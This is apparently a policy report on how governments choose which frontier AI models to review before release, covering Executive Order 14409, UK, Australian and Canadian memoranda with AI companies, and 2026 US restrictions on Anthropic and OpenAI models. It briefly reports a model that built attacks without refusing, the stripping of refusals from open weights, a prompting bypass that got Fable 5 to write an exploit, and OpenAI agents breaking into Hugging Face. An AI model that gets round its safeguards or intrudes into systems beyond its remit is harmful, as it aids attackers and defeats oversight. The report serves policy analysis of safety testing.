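A developer's home country determines which courts can reach it and how far officials trust it with secrets. The developer knows from the start whether it meets a nationality criterion, and can change that only by moving. But nationality does not show how risky a developer's models are. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 includes one from France's Mistral and one from China's DeepSeek. A domestic-only scheme excludes such foreign companies from both the burdens and the benefits of a review.

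Inviting foreign developers to join would also be complicated. Under the 2026 executive order, they would be submitting models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this could raise security concerns in the developers' own countries. A French company, for example, would have to explain to its government why it gave an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

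There is good reason to test open models before release. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and those people can remove the model's refusals. However, a coverage criterion based on open release would rely on the developer's stated plans, and a company could publish the weights of a "closed" model the day after its review ended. Exempting open models would reward developers for publishing weights, however risky the model. Neither the EU's systemic-risk threshold nor SB 53's definition of a frontier model exempts them.

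Willingness to cooperate is the easiest criterion for officials to apply, but also the easiest for developers to avoid. As with CAISI's first two agreements, only developers that volunteer take on obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the executive order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

### How Executive Order 14409 designates a model

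President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Under the order, coverage depends on both a model's measured capability and its developer's willingness to take part.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, first had 60 days to lead the development of a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They only had to consult the head of NIST. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

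The Director of the NSA then makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The phrase is ambiguous. The order's preceding sentence requires only the threshold to be determined, so read literally, the Director sets the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, thinks the Director instead decides which models are over it, and Ropes & Gray agree. This second reading fits the whole scheme better, since somebody has to designate the models, but the drafting is careless for such an important power.

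A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, who get it before the public. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when those partners get the model. The government also helps to choose the partners. The order calls for protection of the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

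The 30-day limit was a compromise. An earlier, unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an anonymous source who credited David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, with securing the shorter period, keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory, and limiting the order to advanced models. If this single account is right, bargaining as well as risk assessment influenced the choice of whom to cover.

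Finally, the order disclaims any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Formally, a developer can decline to take part and still release its model, though De Mooy thinks companies probably complied that summer because resisting would have been worse for them. Another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer who believed that the NSA had treated a competitor more leniently could not sue under the order itself.

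### Secret tests and public thresholds

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Director might designate a harmless model and delay it needlessly, or fail to designate a dangerous one, and no outside expert would be able to notice. Developers also cannot check whether the NSA treats their rivals the same way, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

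The Director both writes the standard and applies it. This is troubling because the standard is secret and, as Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes, the order does not set out an appeal process. Many regulators also write and apply their own rules, but they usually publish them, and the people they regulate can usually appeal to someone else.

The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do the testing. They already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would report whether a model exceeded the threshold, and the Director would still make the decision. The memo estimates the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year, several times CAISI's budget, and $20–50 million a year after that. Agencies that are implementing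 the order fund these centres, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. Still, if the Director overruled them, there would be a written record of their findings.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A benchmark written by the NSA could show other countries which weaknesses the agency knows about and how it exploits them. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the results worthless.

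CAISI's work offers some evidence on the second point. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests, some of them unpublished, and placed the model about eight months behind the frontier. The gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public tests, because DeepSeek also chose which results to report and left out at least one public benchmark on which the model did badly. But testers clearly benefit from questions that a developer has not seen.

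De Mooy accepts this argument for hiding the questions, but wants the government to publish a description of the capabilities that trigger the AI review. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to see the model. US export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes the encryption key length and computing power at which the rules apply, but keeps its assessment methods classified.

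The comparison isn't exact, because an engineer can read the length of a key from the design, whereas somebody has to test whether a model can break into a company's network. UK AISI and CAISI have already publicly described such a test, "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The government could announce that it will review any model that completes an attack of this difficulty in, say, half its attempts, and then test models on a different network that it keeps secret. A developer could build a similar network to estimate roughly whether its model would be reviewed. Ropes & Gray warn that developers may currently have no way of knowing.

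A public threshold would make unequal treatment easier to spot, because a developer whose model went through review could point to a rival's model that had similar results but did not. It would also let developers aim to stay below it. A company that makes its model worse at hacking to avoid a month's delay has done more or less what the government wanted. The danger is that a company will hide the skill instead, and the right defence against that is to keep the test questions secret.

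### Four invented developers

Suppose that four developers have each finished a model:

- A used 4×10^26 operations and has revenue of $20 billion.
- B used 2×10^26 operations and has revenue of $100 million.
- C used 5×10^25 operations and has revenue of $50 million. It gave its model strong hacking skills after the main training run.
- D used 3×10^26 operations and has revenue of $2 billion. It is based abroad and publishes its weights.

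The table shows which developers each rule covers, assuming that A, B and C are American, that all four developers offer their models in California and the EU, and that the compute figures include later training.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: over 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, frontier developer: over 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 53, large frontier developer: also over $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No | Yes |
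| A public test of hacking skill | Depends on score | Depends on score | Yes | Depends on score |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| American developers only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

New York's results will match California's from January 2027. A rule based on willingness has no row because it would cover whoever volunteered.

A hacking test is meant to identify developers like C, but SB 53 does not cover C and would not even if C doubled its compute. The EU covers C, but only because its compute threshold is low. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, as some would like, it could cover C only by noticing its model and designating it individually. C's model probably meets the benchmark in the executive order, but C has to come forward, and a month's wait may be too long for a company with $50 million in revenue.

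California's law treats A and B unevenly if their models are equally dangerous, because A has to write and follow a safety framework while B only has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but B is small without being obviously behind. The legislature did foresee part of this problem, because it also found that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law.

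Both laws cover D on paper, though California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. A domestic-only scheme excludes D. The executive order does not mention nationality, but D would have to be willing to show the NSA its model. A review would also achieve much less if D had already published the weights.

The government could combine the rules, using compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which to review fully. De Mooy recommends something like this, with a further check when a developer changes a model substantially after training. With the compute threshold at 10^25, the government would test all four models, find C's, and quickly dismiss any that were poor at hacking. The number of tests would be a problem, because dozens of models have already passed that threshold and CAISI is a small office.

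### Testing without an agreement

The government can sometimes test the models of a developer like D without an agreement. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and, according to NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI has not announced a testing agreement with any of these companies, though Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu AI. UK AISI has run its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

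For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It found hacking ability similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating any bad intent. The testing did not require Z.ai's cooperation, take up its engineers' time or cause it any delay.

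The obvious weakness is timing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so anyone could have had the weights for three weeks by 8 July, the date of CAISI's report. The testers were quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July. The model completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. But its hosting limited which tests the testers could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They had a few days' warning before the weights were due and no agreed way to ask Moonshot to delay publishing them.

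An agreement can also provide much that downloaded weights cannot. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may have filters that the bare model lacks, and it warned that results there could differ. It could not examine any stronger unreleased models or learn from the weights about any safety incidents at the company. If a developer stops publishing its weights, outside testers are limited to what they can observe through its public service.

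CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the model's trained refusals in place. Anyone with the weights can remove them, so the results on misuse are a lower bound. Testing the model without the refusals would also have been useful, and CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to remove them.

Executive Order 14409 does not clearly prevent the NSA Director from designating an open Chinese model as a covered frontier model based on tests like these. The designation would achieve very little, because the order has consequences for a developer only if the developer agrees to them.

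## Company-by-company memoranda in the United Kingdom and other countries

Britain deals with AI companies mostly one at a time, and it has published more of the resulting agreements than the United States. By March 2026 its government had signed AI memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question. Kanishka Narayan was then a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handled the memoranda. DSIT was also the parent department of UK AISI, so the same ministers were responsible for testing the companies' models and attracting their investment.

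### What the British texts commit companies to

In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* followed in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* followed in December. Only the December memorandum has "and security" in its full title.

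Microsoft's May 2026 arrangement is with UK AISI itself and covers only research and testing. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* are announcements, not the text of the agreement, so the last column of the table is less certain than the others.

| | Anthropic, Feb 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, Dec 2025 | Microsoft, May 2026 |
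|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and information-sharing | Continued work with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks; no term on model access | "May include" a new programme for sharing technical information; no term on model access | "Priority technical access" to frontier models; fuller technical exchange | Joint work to test frontier models and assess safeguards |
| Joint research | Continues an existing collaboration | May explore safety research | Safety, security and societal resilience | Testing methods, safeguards, and how chatbots affect users in sensitive contexts |
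| Public-service use | Online government information and services | Civil service, justice, defence and security, education | "Gemini for Government"; a version of Gemini for England's curriculum | None announced |
| Investment or infrastructure | Supply chain and future infrastructure, in general terms | Possible part in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for data centres | Support for automated laboratories; no financial commitments | None announced |
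| Exclusivity | No exclusivity clause | No exclusivity clause | No exclusivity clause | None announced |
| Legal effect | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Not stated |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months | Not stated |

All four companies agreed to work with UK AISI on the risks of advanced models and how to reduce them, but their other safety terms vary considerably. Anthropic "will continue" an existing collaboration. Most of OpenAI's undertakings follow "may include", which commits it to very little. Google DeepMind went furthest by agreeing to give UK AISI priority access to its frontier models, though the text doesn't specify who UK AISI has priority over or when it must get access. If the company handed over a model on the morning of its launch, ahead of academic researchers, it could argue that it had complied.

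None of the memoranda or announcements specifies how long before release testing should start, what UK AISI may publish, or what happens if a company stops cooperating. The separate partnerships that Anthropic and OpenAI already had with UK AISI may cover some of these points, but the memoranda mention them without giving their terms. A rival can therefore read what Anthropic hopes to do for government websites but not what it gives UK AISI for testing.

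Established working habits seem to have mattered more than the wording of the memoranda. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed dozens of weaknesses before releasing their models, thanks to their work with UK AISI. These are the two companies whose memoranda have no term on model access.

The habit broke in September 2026. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic's first refusal to submit a model led to fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. The White House later asked that American officials be allowed to test new models first, and Kelly relays a report that this request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol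 and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before that report.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this restored access after 17 days. By then the three models had been out for nearly three weeks.

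Neither company broke the published terms of its memorandum. Anthropic had agreed to continue doing research, and OpenAI had agreed to an information programme that might or might not happen. A company can do both without giving UK AISI a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give UK AISI the power to compel access.

### Who got a memorandum

The nearest thing to a published selection criterion is a remark in Narayan's first answer. Asked how many of the memoranda were with companies headquartered in the UK, Narayan gave no number but replied that all five companies "have significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". The same is true of many other companies, including Meta, which has large offices in London, and Stability AI, which has its headquarters there, but neither was on the list. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London,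 but the legal party to its memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. On a strict count, there may be no memoranda with companies headquartered in the UK.

None of the memoranda describes how a company can apply for one. A British start-up that wanted the same standing would have to guess whether it depended on the quality of its model, the size of its office or its access to the minister.

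Two smaller companies also signed memoranda, with lighter safety terms. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), the Canadian developer's work with UK AISI "may include exploring research collaborations", and the text does not mention access to models for testing. ElevenLabs, which makes speech-generation software, signed in June 2026. Its research with UK AISI includes controlled studies of whether people can detect AI-generated voices, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026). The text describes ElevenLabs as founded in the UK, with its European headquarters in London, which makes it the closest of the six signatories to a British company.

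These lighter terms are probably fair. Cohere sells mostly to businesses, and its models are not among the most capable. A speech generator poses different dangers from a model that can break into networks. Fully testing Cohere's models or the speech generator before release would take up testers whom UK AISI needs elsewhere.

The other sections of the memoranda depend on what each company sells, not on risk. Cohere's has a section on defence, under which its work with the government might include "informing the development of policy positions". Written agreements rarely give companies a say in policy, and the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no such provision. It may mean no more than a few seminars for officials, but a rival that sells to the armed forces would have good reason to ask for the same provision.

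### When the tester's department wants the company's business

The UK government's press release for the OpenAI memorandum, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, opens with possible investment in infrastructure and growth zones. It then describes the information OpenAI will share with UK AISI, followed by the company's plan to expand in Britain. The government presumably put all of this in one document so that a minister could announce it as a single success.

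Suppose that UK AISI finds a serious weakness in a model a week before a minister opens its developer's new laboratory. Even if the testers do their job perfectly, other officials decide whether to publish the finding, how bluntly to word it, and how hard to press the company for another week of testing. Those officials also want the laboratory. Without anyone being ordered to lie, the summary could become a little vaguer, or the request for another week could go unsent, and an outsider reading the result wouldn't notice.

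Buying the company's products adds to the pressure, because a bad test result then embarrasses the department that chose them. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* describes a similar worry that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions.

Covering both model testing and commercial matters in one memorandum has some merit. UK AISI cannot compel a company to provide a model, so it relies on companies wanting good relations with Britain, and a company that hopes to sell software to the civil service has a reason to cooperate with testers. But the company can apply pressure too, by hinting that it might build its data centre elsewhere. Britain's leverage also proved weak in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave more weight to a request from the White House than to whatever they hoped to gain in London.

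DSIT recognised part of the problem, and the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Cohere and ElevenLabs all have a sentence about procurement. The wording in the first two is odd (the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions"), but presumably means that signing neither helps nor hurts a later bid. Google DeepMind's memorandum states more clearly that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process.

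Google DeepMind and DSIT also declared that they do not intend to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurements. Such a conflict arises when, for example, a company helps a department work out what it needs and then bids to supply it. That could easily happen here, since the same memorandum allows Google DeepMind to offer departments engineering help while it explores a "Gemini for Government" product for them. None of the five texts makes a similar statement about testing, such as a promise that a company's investments will not affect what UK AISI examines or publishes.

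Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to keep a memorandum and a contract separate. DSIT selected the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. Anthropic said in its announcement that this built on the memorandum, and that it and DSIT had been working since the signing on how to bring AI into government services. Anthropic may well have had the best bid, but even with the memorandum's sentence about procurement, a competitor that had not signed one would have started with less knowledge of what the department wanted.

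Separate documents for safety work help a little. The Microsoft arrangement shows that UK AISI can sign an agreement limited to safety, though Microsoft already sells a great deal of software to the government. Google DeepMind also signed a second memorandum with UK AISI, covering joint publications and research into monitoring the reasoning that models write out. However, AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents this memorandum as an important part of the department's wider partnership with the company. ElevenLabs started a research partnership with UK AISI in February 2026 and had a general memorandum four months later. If companies come to see safety research as the first step towards a commercial relationship, separating the documents will make little difference.

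Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise UK AISI not to take the lead in deploying AI across the public sector, mainly because this would overstretch its technical staff. The institute would also be promoting products that it tests. They propose that UK AISI help British testing firms win business, but this would need a wider mandate from ministers and create a milder version of the same problem.

### What critics said and how ministers replied

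Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees about data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reports that academics and digital-rights campaigners also criticised the deal, and notes that it has no means of enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* raises the broader objection that Britain keeps embedding dominant American firms in its public institutions.

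This last complaint is more about American companies as a group than about favouritism among them. IT Pro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* observed that civil servants would now have tools from the three most prominent AI developers. Having all three gives the government some protection against dependence on any one of them, but it does not protect a British company trying to join them.

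Later evidence supports the complaint about detail. When asked in March 2026 whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Narayan named none. He pointed to the published texts and gave examples of current work, including the GOV.UK assistant and a collaboration between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice.

That same month, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the technology department had admitted, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum. Both statements can be true, because the reply covered only that department's trials and the Ministry of Justice is separate. Valliance, the consultancy that made the request, describes itself as "AI-native", so it may benefit commercially from slow progress in government. If little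 came of the memorandum, OpenAI gained less from it than its critics feared, though it would still have had the publicity.

Narayan (2026) gave a fuller defence in an April letter to Onwurah. He wrote that officials choose suppliers for value for money, security and effective delivery, and that a new Sovereign AI Fund would invest in young companies and let the government become an early customer of some of them. He also pointed to competition law. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority impose special rules on the company. The authority had since announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software.

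Google is a good example, since its designation came only two months before the memorandum and the partnership evidently did not give the company immunity. But the competition authority is an independent regulator with powers from Parliament. UK AISI has neither that independence nor such powers; it sits inside government and relies on goodwill.

MPs returned to this weakness in the autumn. On 4 September, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Narayan (2026), by then Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, wrote to another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits it to none of them. In November, the Business, Innovation,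 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

### Officials who go to work for the companies

A company can also gain an advantage by hiring people who know how the government works. Britain reviews such appointments and has published detailed advice on one of them, Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic. Sunak was prime minister until July 2024. In 2025 he applied to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company and said he would give the money to charity.

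The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs, considered whether anybody could reasonably see the job as a reward for something Sunak had done in office, and whether his knowledge and contacts would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. The committee had Sunak's account, an assessment from the Cabinet Office and written assurances from Anthropic.

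ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) clears Sunak on the first question. Apart from possible encounters at large events, he had met Anthropic once, at a round table with other AI companies in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to the company, and the government signed its memorandum with Anthropic after he left office.

Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, so much of what he knew was out of date, but the committee thought it would be hard to show that all of it was. It also thought it reasonable to worry that his appointment at Anthropic could be seen to offer unfair access and influence at a time of heavy lobbying over AI regulation. It therefore set conditions. For two years from his last day in office, Sunak was not to lobby the UK government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts.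 He was to limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and was never to use privileged information from his time in office.

These rules are sensible, and nothing in the advice suggests that Sunak or Anthropic acted improperly. But the conditions ran only from July 2024 to July 2026, ending before the busiest months yet for AI policy. A separate ban on paid lobbying still applies to Sunak for as long as he remains an MP. The review also covered only Sunak's conduct, and it was not ACOBA's job to assess whether the memorandum itself gave Anthropic an unfair advantage.

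Matt Clifford's case was more awkward because he was going to work for Anthropic while still chairing a public agency. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter to Onwurah from the science minister, Chris McDonald. They decided that he could stay at ARIA if he took no part in decisions that might benefit the company and kept ARIA's information from it. The public found out on 2 September. Onwurah called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest two days later, and Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September.

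Matt Clifford agreed to remain as chair of ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Under the stricter rules that McDonald (2026) listed for those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how the rules were working. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department manages conflicts of interest. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) shows that a second group of MPs wanted to know why officials had been willing to let him stay.

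ARIA already had commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic says Clifford was not involved in the licence discussions and could not see them, which may well be right. The original rules, which officials agreed privately in August, might also have worked, but four days of publicity in September ended the arrangement. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argued that smaller companies would now compete against a very well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to have been their champion.

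### Australia and Canada

Australia has used something close to a standard form. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April (Australian Government, 2026) and one with Microsoft on 23 April (Australian Government, 2026). Their opening sections and the core of their closing clauses are almost word for word the same. Like the British texts, both memoranda are not legally binding and combine safety with investment, skills and the use of AI by civil servants.

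The closing clause is better than Britain's. It rules out preferential treatment in grant programmes and regulatory decisions as well as in procurement, and it preserves the government's freedom to make similar arrangements with other companies. A rival that suspected a regulatory decision was too lenient could cite the clause to the minister, but could not sue to enforce it.

Both memoranda also refer to the government's published *Expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers*. Microsoft "commits to meeting" them, while Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with them. The wording differs slightly, but the standard is the same for both companies, and any other company can read it before negotiating. Britain's memoranda contain no close equivalent.

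The safety terms are much less uniform. Anthropic's take up two short paragraphs, on technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and possible work with universities. Microsoft's are longer and add research into people's emotional dependence on chatbots, the protection of young users and national cyber security. Some of the difference makes sense because Microsoft has far more customers and decades of government business in Australia. But Anthropic also runs a popular chatbot, and its terms don't cover emotional dependence or young users.

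According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic says it will also take part in joint safety and security evaluations with the Australian institute, as it does with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. The memorandum mentions exchanges and collaboration but not evaluations. Either the details are in another document or the company has promised more in its publicity than in the memorandum.

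Australia's National AI Plan uses a familiar selection criterion, committing the government to arrangements with "leading AI and tech companies", according to GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026). The industry minister, Tim Ayres, described Anthropic as "a global leader in AI technology, safety and research". The first two partners are both American. The texts mention Australian start-ups as businesses that the partners will support, but neither text shows whether the government offered a local developer a memorandum of its own.

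Canada started with a domestic developer, Toronto-based Cohere. Their memorandum covers government services, talent, AI security and research, much as Cohere's British one does. It also includes Cohere's commitment to build data centres in Canada, which follows a C$240 million investment in the company from the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The investment was roughly 1.7 times Cohere's annual revenue, which was then running at about C$138 million.

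A government that worries about depending on American companies can legitimately back a domestic one, and Canada's investment in Cohere came from an announced programme, the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. But the investment makes the conflict between testing and trade worse than in Britain. DSIT hopes that companies will invest, and would be embarrassed if one of them turned out to have a dangerous model. The Canadian government has already put money into Cohere, so a damaging test result would reflect badly on its own investment.

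## The United States in 2026: unpublished terms and unequal treatment

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to volunteer for its tests. It ordered Anthropic to cut off users and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch, and it published very little about either decision. By then the government had also spent three months in a separate dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models.

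### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which conflicted with both prohibitions.

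Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises a court opinion that dates what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems, and three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

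A customer can insist on its own terms and buy from someone else, and the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI. But the designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic lost business with companies that may have had no objection to its terms.

The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government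 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude in the meantime.

None of this concerned pre-release testing, which Anthropic continued to do with other parts of the government. But these events are an obvious reason to suspect that officials held a grudge when they later treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI.

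### Anthropic's models leave the market and return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

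The department cited national security but gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

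Researchers at Amazon found the bypass, a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models. Nothing suggests that it acted in bad faith, and a company that finds such a weakness ought to report it. But a small security firm with the same finding would have had much more trouble reaching a cabinet secretary.

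Anthropic repeated the experiment on other models and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including some of its own much weaker ones. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the danger, but CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* also describes the reported capabilities as already available in older commercial, open-source and Chinese models.

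The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so Anthropic had done what a company is expected to do under a pre-deployment testing agreement. A different government office still took the model off the market three days after its release.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 30 June he told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because the 26 June approval covered only some US organisations.

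According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

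Anthropic announced several broader commitments at the same time. It would give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign its own staff to work beside government testers, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These commitments go well beyond submitting a model for evaluation. Anthropic did not specify which of them the government had required and which the company had offered. It also called for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", an understandable request given its experience over the previous month.

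### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. They wanted time for security testing while the administration built its review framework. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

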